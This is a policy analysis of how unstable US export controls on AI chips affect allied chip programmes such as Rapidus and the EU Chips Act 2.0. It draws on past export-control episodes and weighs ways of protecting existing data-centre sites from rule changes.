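Japan is trying to skip several generations of chip manufacturing. Rapidus, which Toyota, Sony, SoftBank and five other Japanese firms set up in August 2022, plans to make 2nm chips on the northern island of Hokkaido. It has received $15 billion in government support, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026) puts the company's total funding as of June at just ¥424.95 billion (about $2.7 billion), probably because it counts only money raised by selling shares.

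Rapidus started its pilot line in April 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*. James (2026) reported in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* that by July 2026 the company had a working 2nm prototype and 60 potential customers, but none had committed to a large order.

On 3 December 2026 Rapidus postponed production of its high-performance chips for AI data centres to the year beginning April 2028 or later. It had planned to start making them at the same time as its standard 2nm chips, which are for uses such as cars and robots. It still intends to start making the standard chips between October 2027 and March 2028. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the delay to the process design kit, the set of instructions that designers need to prepare a chip for a particular factory. The AI version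 of the kit is more complicated and is not ready.

Rapidus attributes the delay to customers who keep asking for more, but it also has technical problems. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026), published in November, describes trouble with the small memory cells inside the processor. 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026) also mentions slow progress on these cells and difficulty with stable production. 环球网 belongs to a Chinese state newspaper group that may be keen to report a Japanese setback, but its account follows one in Japan's leading business daily. TSMC has been making 2nm chips in volume for Apple since the summer of 2026, and will have nearly two years of experience with 2nm production by the time Rapidus makes its first AI chips.

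### South Korea and India

South Korea already has accelerators to sell. Its chip companies include Rebellions, founded in 2020, and FuriosaAI, founded in 2017. FuriosaAI's RNGD chip went into volume production at TSMC in early 2026. RNGD has about a quarter of an H100's total processing performance (TPP) and uses much less electricity, so it is better suited to running finished models than to training large ones. The government's October 2020 strategy aimed for a fifth of the world AI chip market by 2030. In December 2022 the government promised about ₩826 billion (roughly $630 million) to develop domestic AI chips and use them in South Korean data centres.

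South Korea has its own factories and memory suppliers, so it could increase production faster than any other ally. But its chip designers still have to compete with Nvidia for memory, and the European Commission cites a forecast that supply will meet only about 60% of demand for high-bandwidth memory for much of 2026 and 2027. South Korean companies might favour a domestic customer in a crisis, but in normal times they have good reason to sell to whoever pays most.

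India, a partner, is further behind. In December 2021 it approved a chip programme of ₹760 billion (about $10 billion). The programme's largest factory, which the Tata group is building in Gujarat, will make chips at 28nm and above, which are useful for cars and appliances but far too slow for AI. In early 2025 a minister said that India would have its own GPU within three to five years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes some early domestic hardware, including the ARA GKT1 chip, but notes that India still relies on Nvidia and AMD for GPUs.

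### Did US rules cause these programmes?

The first US chip controls, on China, date from October 2022, and no friendly country needed a licence until 2023, so programmes that governments started before these rules cannot have been responses to them.

| Programme | Start | Main reasons | Accelerators expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Processor Initiative | December 2018 | European supercomputers | None from Rhea1, a general-purpose processor |
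| South Korea's AI chip strategy | October 2020 | A share of a growing market | Already in production |
| India's chip programme | December 2021 | Domestic electronics industry | No firm date |
| First EU Chips Act | Proposed February 2022 | Pandemic shortages, foreign subsidies | None |
| Rapidus | August 2022 | An alternative to TSMC | April 2028 or later |
| DARE | March 2025 | European supercomputers, less dependence on foreign designs | Still in development |
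| Chips Act 2.0 | Proposed June 2026 | Several, including the Diffusion Rule | Pilot production 2030–2033 |

The dates rule out unstable US rules as the original cause of the first five. The stated reasons also support this conclusion. In 2026, the European Commission said it had proposed the first Chips Act because of the pandemic and competition from countries that subsidise their chip industries. By then it had strong political reasons to mention American export rules as well, so their omission is fairly good evidence that they were not an original cause.

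Rapidus is an even weaker example of independence from Washington. Japan and the United States agreed to cooperate on advanced chips in May 2022, three months before the company was founded, and the American company IBM provides Rapidus's 2nm technology. An analyst quoted by 环球网 describes the goal as giving the world an alternative to TSMC. Rapidus could therefore protect Japan if a war or blockade stopped exports from Taiwan, but it would hardly protect Japan from BIS rules.

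US rules may have caused a programme to grow even if it began for other reasons. If so, spending should have risen most in the countries that the rules threatened most. But Japan and South Korea were in the Diffusion Rule's top tier, and Japan has kept increasing its support for Rapidus although Japanese buyers have never faced a ceiling on AI chip purchases. Malaysia, which has faced two adverse rule changes, has no comparable project. This comparison is rough, because Japan and South Korea had the engineers and companies to make such projects plausible whatever the rules.

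The EU's Chips Act 2.0 is the allied programme most likely to have come about partly because US rules were unstable. The European Commission cites the Diffusion Rule as an example of how export controls can threaten Europe, and complains that it would have split the EU's single market into two classes. The rule put 17 of the 27 member states in its middle tier. In March 2025, while the rule was still due to take effect, 54 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission asking for a revised law centred on AI chips.

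But Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, called for a new European chip strategy in September 2024, four months before the Diffusion Rule. The same impact assessment also says that pandemic shortages cost European carmakers over €100 billion, and that a 2025 dispute over the Dutch-based chipmaker Nexperia, which led China to restrict the company's exports, cost about €5 billion in lost output. It also says that a conflict over Taiwan could cut world GDP by about 10%. The Diffusion Rule never stopped a shipment to Europe. Officials who want a larger budget also have an incentive to list as many threats as they can, so the rule's appearance in the document does not prove that it changed their minds.

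The rule may have affected the new law's content more than the decision to write it, by making AI chips a higher priority. The rule's effect is hard to separate from the market's, since the Commission expects AI to account for over 70% of chip sales by 2030. The order against Anthropic came nine days after the proposal, but it could still influence the final version of the law.

Defence concerns may also lead allies to build their own chips. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that high military spending and fear of dependence are together pushing more countries to develop their own AI. A government that worries about war might buy domestic chips, as might one that worries about BIS, but the chips' design would differ. A government mainly afraid of US licences would try to replace American software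 and machines first, but so far the allies have put much more money into factories that need both than into replacing them.

That could also mean governments consider the task hopeless. The European Commission writes that moving the whole supply chain to Europe is "neither realistic nor desirable", though it recognises the danger of depending on American software. The projects governments choose are therefore better evidence of what they think they can achieve than of what they fear.

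### A factory takes longer than a rule lasts

If Rapidus keeps to its new timetable, it will produce its first AI chips for data centres nearly six years after it was founded. Since October 2022, the US rules for a Malaysian buyer have changed about every 17 months. At that pace, a government that started a similar company today would see about four more changes before the company produced its first such chips.

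A rule on chip access can end before a company gets approval to build a chip factory in response. European authorities take 10 to 18 months to approve a chip factory, compared with about six months in South Korea or Taiwan. The Trump administration stopped the Diffusion Rule less than four months after its publication, so a company that had applied for a permit the day the rule was published would still have been waiting when it was stopped.

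Building a factory in response to a particular rule therefore makes little sense. But a government might reasonably build one because it no longer expects any American promise to last into the 2030s. A favourable revision to the rules would not remove that distrust. Japan will probably keep the Rapidus plant running once it has spent most of the money, even if BIS removes every restriction on allies.

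### Small stakes

Governments can pay for a design team or a pilot line without committing to a complete domestic industry, then expand it only if access to American chips gets worse. Economists call this a growth option, and it is like reserving a site before deciding whether to build a data centre.

Suppose a complete programme to build a country's own AI chips costs $25 billion. The programme would be worth $40 billion to the country if the United States cut off its chip supply, but only $10 billion otherwise, since buyers would mostly prefer Nvidia. The country could instead fund a design team for $0.5 billion, then spend the $25 billion if a cut-off came. Waiting several more years for results would reduce the programme's value in a cut-off from $40 billion to $30 billion. The chance of a cut-off is 20%, and interest is ignored.

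| Choice now | Net result if access continues | Net result after a cut-off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete programme | −$15.0bn | +$15.0bn | −$9.0bn |
| Design team, expanded only if needed | −$0.5bn | +$4.5bn | +$0.5bn |

The design team is worth paying for if the chance of a cut-off is above 10%, but the complete programme is the better choice only if that chance is above 58%.

As with the reserved site, greater uncertainty makes the small stake more attractive. If the programme were worth $60 billion after a cut-off but only $5 billion otherwise, its average value would be the same as before, and building all of it now would still lose $9 billion. But the design team's average gain would rise from $0.5 billion to $4.5 billion. Unstable rules can therefore encourage small projects without giving allies a reason to start large ones.

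The gain depends on how quickly the country can expand. If waiting for the factory cost it $12.5 billion instead of $10 billion, the design team would only break even. South Korea has the most to gain from a small stake because Samsung already has the factories. A European design team would depend on Asian factories, and the United States could stop those factories from making the team's chips. If that happened in half of all cut-offs, the team in the example would again only break even.

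The EU's plan for public purchases follows this approach. Public buyers would pay for accelerators in phases, test the prototypes and order more only if they worked. In November 2026 the EU also launched a €525 million initiative for chip-design start-ups, according to Euronews' *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026). This funding is only 2% to 3% of the cost of a leading-edge factory.

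Governments with limited budgets would also choose small projects, so size alone does not show that they are responding to uncertainty. CSET adds that countries behind the leaders may care more about adopting AI quickly than about controlling every part of it. A cheap design project also lets these countries keep buying from Nvidia while they find out whether it works.

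## What happened when other export controls became unpredictable?

The United States has restricted friendly countries' access to AI chips only since 2023, so it is too early to know whether buyers who look for another supplier will find one. Disputes over satellites, chip materials, rare earths and chipmaking machines give some idea. Buyers switched within months when another supplier could already make nearly the same thing. Otherwise, they mostly kept buying from the same country for years, even when their governments paid for the search for alternatives.

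### American satellite parts after 1999

In March 1999 the US State Department took over export licensing for commercial satellites from the Commerce Department, which had handled it only since 1996. The State Department also put the satellites on the Munitions List, which otherwise covers military equipment. Congress had ordered the change after two American satellite makers, Hughes and Loral, allegedly helped China find out why its rockets had failed.

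The munitions rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), apply to an American part wherever it goes. A French company that put one American connector into a satellite needed US permission to sell that satellite abroad. Commerce's rules normally waived this requirement if controlled American parts made up less than 25% of the value. Like ITAR, the November 2026 chip rule sets no minimum American share.

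Some buyers gave up American parts. Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008) quotes the Canadian supplier Com Dev, which had cut its American purchases because it found the licence delays "unacceptable". In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly contained nothing on the Munitions List.

The main official review, the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), attributes these satellites to uncertainty about getting a licence. Yet the US government hardly ever refused one to an ally. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 applications to send satellite parts to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7% without conditions and 4% with conditions, and refused or returned about six applications. Buyers who expected difficulty may not have applied, so these figures probably understate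 the obstacle somewhat.

A satellite builder could have good reason to avoid American parts even if it were sure of getting a licence. If an American part is $200,000 cheaper than a European one, but waiting for the licence delays a $150 million satellite by a month, the delay costs $1 million at 8% interest, five times the saving. A data centre operator cannot give up American accelerators as easily.

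Alcatel took six years after the rule change to launch an "ITAR-free" satellite on a Chinese rocket, according to Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*. By 2013 its successor, Thales Alenia Space, had dropped the product line. SpaceNews reports that the company blamed the State Department for trying to bring every component under ITAR. The department found that the best-selling model had never been free of controlled parts, because some American suppliers had shipped such parts without a licence.

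Estimates of how much business American companies lost are unreliable. Their share of world satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, and a US government study attributed the decline to ITAR. The Space Review estimates that Alcatel's share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004. In an official survey, American companies said they lost $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 because of licensing problems, but they had an interest in looser rules.

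Hoffner points out that the American share had risen to 69% by 2013, when satellites were still on the Munitions List, and that the telecoms crash after 2000 had bankrupted several American satellite operators. He adds that companies record revenue when a satellite is launched, usually three years or more after the order, so the 63% came largely from orders placed in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied. But many of the satellites launched in 2002–05 would have been ordered just after the 1999 change, when one would expect ITAR to do the most damage, which weakens this last argument. The recovery by 2013 is stronger evidence that, although ITAR may have cost American companies some orders for a few years, it did not drive buyers away for good.

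In 2014 the US government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's list, according to SatNews' *Satellite Export Controls Now Fundamentally Changed* (2014). It kept the ban on sending them to China, which Hoffner identifies as the main market for ITAR-free satellites. Some foreign companies still advertise products as ITAR-free, according to CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*. But Space Intel Report found that in April 2026 Thales Alenia Space described US rules as a risk, though "not a showstopper", and that it still spends over $100 million a year in the United States.

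### Japan's controls on chip materials for South Korea

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced that its companies would need a separate licence for each sale of three materials to South Korea. Exporters had been using bulk licences that covered many sales. The materials were hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, which is used in flexible displays. EY (2019) reports that the change took effect on 4 July, giving buyers three days' notice, the same as the November 2026 chip rule. In August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of most trusted destinations.

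Japan said it tightened export controls on South Korea because the country had failed to stop the resale of sensitive goods. Most of the press saw the controls as retaliation for South Korean court rulings on forced labour during the Second World War. If the press was right, a chipmaker could not have predicted the controls by studying Japan's security policy.

*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) compares Japan's sales of the three materials to South Korea with Japan's sales of similar products and its sales to other countries. The table combines the paper's results with South Korean trade figures from Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*.

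| Material | Japan's share of South Korean imports, 2018 | Effect on Japanese sales, July–September 2019 | Japan's share, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32% | Down 97% | 8% |
| Photoresist | 88% | No clear fall | 77% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 21% | No clear fall | About 10 points lower than in 2019 |

South Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride hardly changed, because it bought more from Taiwan and the United States. Some of the American supply may have come from Japan. In an earlier version of the study, Makioka and Zhang (2023) found that Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to the United States rose by 95%, and they could not rule out that some of it went on to South Korea. Domestic companies also helped. SoulBrain doubled its planned output of the high-purity liquid, and SK Materials learned to make the gas, according to ETNews. Asia Economy's *3 Years of Japan's Export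 Restrictions* reports that imports from Japan rose by 34% in 2021, but they were still only about a fifth of their 2018 level.

Photoresist was much harder to replace. The controls covered only photoresist for the most advanced lithography. This made up less than 1% of the customs category by weight, so a fall in its trade might not show up in the overall figures. But any interruption was short. Japan approved a first shipment within about five weeks, according to SemiMedia's *Japan approves export of some semiconductor materials to South Korea* (2019), and by December it was allowing three-year bulk licences for some sales.

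South Korean companies still looked for other sources. The value of photoresist imports from Belgium rose more than tenfold in the first three months, though from under 1% of the total. Makioka and Zhang cite press reports that Samsung was buying advanced photoresist from a Belgian joint venture part-owned by JSR, a Japanese company. Jang reports in *Japan Accelerates Semiconductor Process Market Share* that Samsung and SK Hynix had also invested in Inpria, an American photoresist developer, but that JSR bought it too.

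Samsung had thus avoided Japan's export controls while still using Japanese technology. Buyers of American accelerators cannot do the same, because the US foreign direct product rule would still cover an Nvidia chip made in Belgium.

The South Korean government put ₩248.5 billion (about $210 million) into research on materials, parts and equipment after the controls, according to Asia Economy's *Dependence on SoBuJang Decreased*. SemiMedia (2025), using a slightly different count from the table's, reports that Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports fell from 93% in 2018 to 65% in 2024. Part of that fall came after Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Even as Japan's share fell, South Korea's chip industry grew so much that it spent more on Japanese photoresist in 2020 than in 2018, according to Asia Economy.

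Makioka and Zhang also estimate that South Korean imports of Dutch and German chipmaking machines fell by more than 97% in the third quarter of 2019. They suggest that companies postponed buying machines because they might lack the chemicals to run them. The estimate is doubtful, since demand for memory chips was weak at the time and the earlier version of the study reported no noticeable change in the raw import figures.

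### China's rare earths and Japan

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which are essential for the strong magnets in electric motors. In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard vessels near disputed islands, and Japan arrested the captain. Shipments of rare earths from China to Japan then stopped for nearly two months, according to Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea*.

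*Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* questions whether there was a ban. But all 31 companies that traded in rare earths reported obstacles in a Japanese government survey that month, according to ChinaTalk's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*. An unofficial stoppage is in some ways worse for a buyer than a published rule, because the buyer can't look up what it covers or when it ends.

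Japan responded within weeks. In October 2010 the government prepared a ¥100 billion package (about $1.2 billion), according to the World Economic Forum's *How Japan solved its rare earth minerals dependency issue* (2023). The package paid for recycling, stockpiles, foreign mines, substitute materials and ways to use less rare earth. Quartz reports that JOGMEC, a state agency for metals and energy, later helped rescue the Australian mining company Lynas from collapse.

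Japan got 90% of its rare earths from China in 2010 and 60% in 2023, and its total use halved over that period. For every 100 tonnes it used in 2010, 90 came from China, and by 2023 it used 50 tonnes, of which 30 came from China. Lower use accounts for between half and three-quarters of the fall in purchases from China, depending on which change we count first, and new suppliers account for the rest. The figures are rounded, and Japan may have used less partly because factories moved abroad.

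China had also restricted rare earth supplies to the whole world in 2010, and prices rose tenfold within a year of the collision, so any manufacturer would have had reason to economise even without the stoppage. *Market structure and economic sanctions* (Gholz and Hughes, 2021) argues that ordinary market adjustment kept the cost to Japan low. *Trade and industrial policy in supply chains* finds that the restrictions led foreign manufacturers to innovate, possibly enough to leave them better off.

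Japan's dependence on China for rare earths had returned to around 70% by late 2025 because demand grew faster than the new supply, according to *Lessons from Japan’s efforts to wean itself off Chinese rare earths*. Arms makers may pay extra for a safer source, but companies that compete on price for consumers probably won't.

In January 2026 China announced new controls on exports to Japan without specifying which goods they covered, according to *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses* (Chavez, 2026). Japan's imports of dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat, fell by 82% in the first half of the year. That figure comes from Japan's finance ministry and was relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026). *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*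 (Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026) reports that by July, company filings showed shortages spreading through the Japanese economy.

Japan's efforts evidently did not protect it from another embargo, although the World Economic Forum had suggested in 2023 that they might have. This was partly because Japan depended on China for a few heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium, much more than the overall share indicated. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Lynas agreed in March 2026, more than 15 years after the first stoppage, to reserve 75% of its heavy rare earth oxides for Japan.

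### Yearly licences for South Korean plants in China

Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China with American machines. When the United States restricted exports of such machines to China in 2022, it exempted the two companies and later gave them "validated end-user" status, a permission that did not need yearly renewal. In 2025 it withdrew that status, effective 31 December. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Escape Worst-Case as China VEU Ends* (2025) describes the system of annual reviews that replaced it. Both companies received licences for 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*, and must reapply each year.

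A yearly licence is a poor match for machines that a company expects to use for a decade. Even if each renewal were 95% likely, the chance of getting ten in a row would be about 60%. The licences also seem narrow. IBS Electronics (2026), a components distributor, reports that US officials meant them to maintain current production and not to allow expansion or major upgrades.

Samsung and SK Hynix reacted by spending sooner. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that by August 2026 both companies were raising their equipment spending in China through 2027 as access to Western machines became less predictable. NAND is memory that keeps data when the power is off. The theory predicts earlier spending when a new rule would probably spare existing equipment. But demand for memory was also very strong, which would have justified much of the spending under any rule.

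SK Hynix wanted more American machines to expand its plant in Dalian, and argued that the extra income would help pay for new factories in New York. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reported on 4 November that US officials had held up approval. The delay was awkward because a US tax incentive was due to expire at the end of the year, according to Wang's *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (2026).

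On 4 December Reuters reported that Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, had given up its option to lease land for the New York site (relayed in Ma (2026), *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan*). The $45 billion project had not got beyond that option, so abandoning it cost little. Solidigm says it is considering sites around the world. SK Hynix had an interest in linking the two projects while it was seeking permission in Dalian, and building costs or the tax deadline may have mattered as much to the decision. Neither company appears to have moved any production out of China.

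### How similar are accelerators?

| Product | Substitute at the start | Technical gap | Did the buyer's government pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and parts | European companies | Small | Yes, for space programmes with other aims |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Taiwanese, American and domestic suppliers | Fairly small | Yes, for research |
| Advanced photoresist | Few, some of them Japanese-owned | Large | Yes, for research |
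| Rare earths | Mines outside China, but little processing | Large for the heavy ones | Yes, for mines, recycling and stockpiles |
| American chipmaking machines | No full replacement | Large | No sign of it so far |

AI accelerators are among the harder products to replace, like photoresist and the heavy rare earths, because Chinese chips lag so far behind American ones. Public money helped in these harder cases, but slowly. Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports fell by about 28 percentage points in six years. If American companies' 96% share of the EU's AI chip market fell that fast, they would still have about 68% six years later. The American share would probably fall more slowly, because South Korea already had a strong chemical industry and did not have to avoid every Japanese tool and patent.

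Hydrogen fluoride is a better guide to hosted models, which customers can often replace with open-weight ones.

### Restriction or unpredictability?

Most of these buyers faced both a tighter rule and uncertainty about future rules. A customer who wanted to launch a satellite on a Chinese rocket would have had to avoid American parts even if ITAR had been predictable, so sales of ITAR-free satellites for Chinese launches are evidence that buyers responded to a ban. Com Dev's complaint about delays is better evidence of a response to uncertainty, but it comes from one company.

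The fall in hydrogen fluoride sales was mainly due to the restriction. Japan reviewed these sales especially strictly because the chemical can be used to make weapons, and shipments almost stopped. Photoresist sales soon returned to normal, but South Korean companies kept looking for alternatives for years. Their search looks much more like a sign of distrust, though subsidies and the growth of local suppliers must explain some of it.

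Japan's support for Lynas is also hard to explain by the 2010 stoppage alone, which had ended long before. Lynas could not compete with China on price, and private buyers had not been willing to pay enough to keep it in business. The Japanese government rescued it to protect against another stoppage.

The South Korean plants come closest to testing the effect of unpredictability alone, because at first the United States shortened the permission without stopping the supplies it covered. The early result was more investment in China, the opposite of what a government trying to limit China's chip industry would want. The hold-up in Dalian then added an actual restriction, so the companies' future actions will be harder to interpret.

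## How durable do the rules need to be?

A company that buys American accelerators needs to be able to use them until they wear out, typically after about five years, and then to replace them. The United States could offer that and still revise its export rules for new customers, as long as it protected the sites that companies had already built.

The US government has good reasons to keep revising the rules. Chips improve so quickly that a limit on processing power is soon out of date, and smugglers adapt to each new rule. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A new model can alarm officials even faster. The Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic's models three days after the company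 launched one of them. Investors know that a regulator that promised never to act at short notice would probably break its promise in the next emergency.

### A promise that is tempting to break

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government that always does what seems best at the time can end up with worse results than one bound by a rule, because people act on what they expect it to do. Patents are one of their examples. A government wants to promise a monopoly to whoever invents a product, but once the product exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it. If inventors expect the government to cancel patents at that point, they will invent less.

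A data centre creates the same temptation. The United States may promise a steady supply of chips to persuade developers in Johor to choose American ones. Once the data centre is built, its owner cannot move it and will accept conditions that would have deterred the investment earlier.

A fixed rule removes the temptation but prevents the government from using what it learns later. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), by Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos, studies this trade-off for a person who is tempted to spend too much but may also have a need to spend that nobody else can verify. A fixed budget would leave that person unable to meet the need. Under fairly general conditions, the best arrangement is to require a minimum level of saving and let the person choose how much to save above it.

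BIS is in a similar position because it often acts on secret intelligence. A Malaysian developer cannot tell whether a new restriction is a response to smuggling or a bargaining tactic in a trade dispute. If outsiders could check BIS's reasons, the rule could list the emergencies that justify a change. Since they cannot, the result suggests guaranteeing buyers a minimum level of protection and leaving BIS free to decide everything else.

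Officials may also be more tempted to tighten the rules than to relax them. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had let Huang put national security at risk for profit. Senators are much less likely to summon an official to answer for investment that never happened, such as an unbuilt data centre in Thailand.

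Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) already limit themselves in roughly this way. They promise a maximum tariff on a product and may charge anything below it. Handley and Limão cite evidence that members were less likely to raise tariffs on products with such a maximum. But a maximum can be too high to reassure anyone. India, for example, could triple its average tariff on the goods covered by its promises without breaking them.

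*Uncertainty and Trade Agreements* (Nuno Limão and Giovanni Maggi, 2015) treats trade agreements as a form of insurance. A country can gain from steadier tariffs even if the average tariff stays the same. But an exporter that adjusts easily may do better when tariffs vary, because it can sell more when they are low and less when they are high. The insurance is most valuable to a country that trades a lot, specialises in a few products and cannot easily change what it produces. Johor, with its data centres, fits that description fairly well.

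Limão and Maggi also found that the average US tariff was about twice as volatile from 1860 to 1933 as from 1934 to 1961, after the United States began negotiating reciprocal trade agreements. Much else changed between those periods, so the agreements may not explain all of the drop in volatility.

### Protecting sites or freezing the rule

In the $10 billion example, an unstable rule raises the yearly profit that a developer needs from $1.50 billion to about $1.73 billion. The government could lower that figure to about $1.60 billion by reducing the chance of a revision from 50% to 10% a year. If it instead kept revising the rule as often as before but halved the loss to existing sites, from 60% of their profit to 30%, the developer would need about $1.61 billion.

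Protecting an owner from a new rule for four years would roughly halve the owner's loss. In this example, a dollar of profit due in four years is worth 0.85⁴, or about 52 cents, today, so the owner would lose only about 52% as much. This rough estimate applies if the new rule is permanent. If the government kept revising its rules, with a 50% chance of a change each year, only about 6% of rules would last four years unchanged, and the protection would save owners considerably more.

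| Yearly chance of a revision | Protection for existing sites | Hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | $1.73bn |
| 50% | One year | $1.69bn |
| 50% | Two years | $1.66bn |
| 50% | Four years | $1.61bn |
| 50% | Ten years | $1.54bn |
| 10% | None | $1.60bn |
| 10% | Four years | $1.55bn |

Each of the first four years of protection lowers the hurdle by about $120 million, and each of the next six by only about $70 million. Later profits count for less, partly because of interest and partly because the equipment is ageing. A government therefore gets most of the benefit from a promise that lasts about as long as a generation of chips.

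Lenders would much prefer protection for sites to a rule that changes less often, because they care about the worst case. Suppose a project just meets its hurdle and the government tightens the rule as soon as it opens. With four years' protection, the project could still repay about $7.5 billion over ten years at 8% interest. Without protection, it could repay only $4.3 billion if the rule had a 10% yearly chance of revision, and $4.6 billion if the chance were 50%. The figure is lower at 10% because developers can accept less profitable projects when the rule is less likely to change, but the loss if it does change is no smaller.

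These figures assume that investors trust the promise. If they thought there was a 50% chance that the government would honour four years' protection, the hurdle would be about $1.67 billion, slightly higher than under a two-year promise they fully trusted. A government that is unsure it can keep a long promise may do better to make a shorter one.

The value of the protection also depends on what it covers. If an operator may keep its chips but never replace them, its building can lose $1.6 billion to $2.2 billion in value. This could happen under the November 2026 rule if BIS refused the operator every licence. Yet a right to replacements could gradually make a site much more powerful. If an operator with 10,000 H100s could exchange each for a B200, its total processing power would more than double. If BIS instead capped total processing power at the site's current level, the operator could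 replace its H100s with only about 4,400 B200s. It would stay in business but fall behind competitors with newer equipment.

Protecting existing sites from a tighter rule gives developers who expect one a reason to rush to build, and smugglers can rush too. BIS could reduce that problem by protecting only operators that had already passed a security check. A company that bought chips through a front would then gain nothing by acting early.

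### Ways to make protection last

| Device | What it protects | Cost to security | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | Existing sites, and replacement chips if the exemption covers them | A dishonest operator may keep its chips | BIS can repeal it |
| Notice and comment | Orders and construction already under way | Smugglers get time to stock up | BIS can lawfully skip it |
| Thresholds that follow a published formula | Plans that depend on future chips | Designers can aim just below the limit | BIS can drop the formula, or technology can make it irrelevant |
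| Standing approval for vetted operators | Replacement and expansion | Vetting may miss a front company | BIS can withdraw the approval |
| Bilateral agreement | Buyers in one country, often up to a limit | The United States may be slow to act against a careless partner | Either government can leave, or BIS can delay licences |
| American AI Exports Program | Financing and official support for chosen projects | More chips go abroad, with American suppliers involved | Support does not guarantee a licence |
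| Statute | Whatever Congress puts in it | Mistakes take longer to correct | Congress can amend it or let it expire |

Grandfathering helps existing sites the most, but BIS has so far offered it only "until further notice" or left its limits vague. It would be more useful with a fixed end date and a list of the offences for which an operator would lose its exemption. Even then, BIS could cancel the exemption in an interim final rule with three days' warning, so the promise would be stronger in a contract or a statute.

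By the same approximation, a year's notice before each change would lower the hurdle from $1.73 billion to about $1.69 billion. BIS could limit stockpiling during that year by holding each buyer to its usual rate of orders. Consultation can also show officials where a rule would do unintended damage. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the November rule's threshold and on how it adds up the processing power of linked data centres. But the rule already binds those companies, so their comments can only lead to later changes. In an interview with Tom's Hardware before that rule came out, Kevin Wolf said that even the informal ways of preparing companies had disappeared: "There are no speeches, there's no government outreach, there's no conferences."

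The effect of a fixed threshold can change as technology improves. The November rule's limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 330 B200s. If the next generation of chips improved by as much as the last, about 145 chips would reach the limit, so the rule would begin to affect smaller customers. However, better algorithms would let a Chinese developer train a stronger model with the same processing power, which would make the limit less effective as a security measure.

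BIS could make the threshold easier to predict by setting it each January at, for example, the processing power of 330 of the best chips that had been on sale for two years. Operators could then work out next year's limit themselves. But this would let Chinese customers rent more processing power with each generation of chips. A formula based on what a model can do would track the danger more closely, but officials would have to measure the model's abilities, and customers would find the limit harder to predict.

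Standing approvals suit operators that must keep buying chips. BIS can check a company's owners, customers and security once instead of reviewing every shipment, and then inspect it without warning. But the United States can withdraw these approvals, as it did in 2025 for Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China. Operators would benefit more from a promise that BIS will withdraw approval only for a breach, after giving them a chance to reply, than from a longer approval that BIS could cancel for any reason.

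A government can obtain more through a bilateral agreement than its developers could separately, as the Gulf states did, though their companies still needed licences afterwards. Reciprocity helps such agreements last. Handley and Limão report that Peru and Colombia replaced temporary American trade preferences with reciprocal agreements, arguing that stability mattered for investment in exports. The wider US scheme of one-sided preferences had lapsed at 10 of its last 14 renewals.

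The Netherlands and Japan are well placed to negotiate on chips because the United States needs their help to control chipmaking machines. Malaysia has less to offer or threaten with. It could promise better inspections, but those would protect it only if the United States valued them enough to make concessions in return.

The Commerce Department opened applications to the American AI Exports Program in April 2026. According to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), American companies can form consortia and compete for federal support to sell foreign customers a complete package of AI technology and infrastructure. The programme gives American exporters and some officials a reason to defend the projects it supports, but BIS, which is part of the same department, can still restrict them. The department forced Anthropic to withdraw its models two months after applications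 opened.

CNAS recommends that the programme address buyers' fears of American surveillance and "kill switches". It suggests subsidising confidential computing, which lets a government use a cloud company's machines without showing the company its data. This would protect the government's data but would not guarantee a continued supply of machines. CNAS also wants the programme to offer American open-weight models, which customers could keep even if the rules changed.

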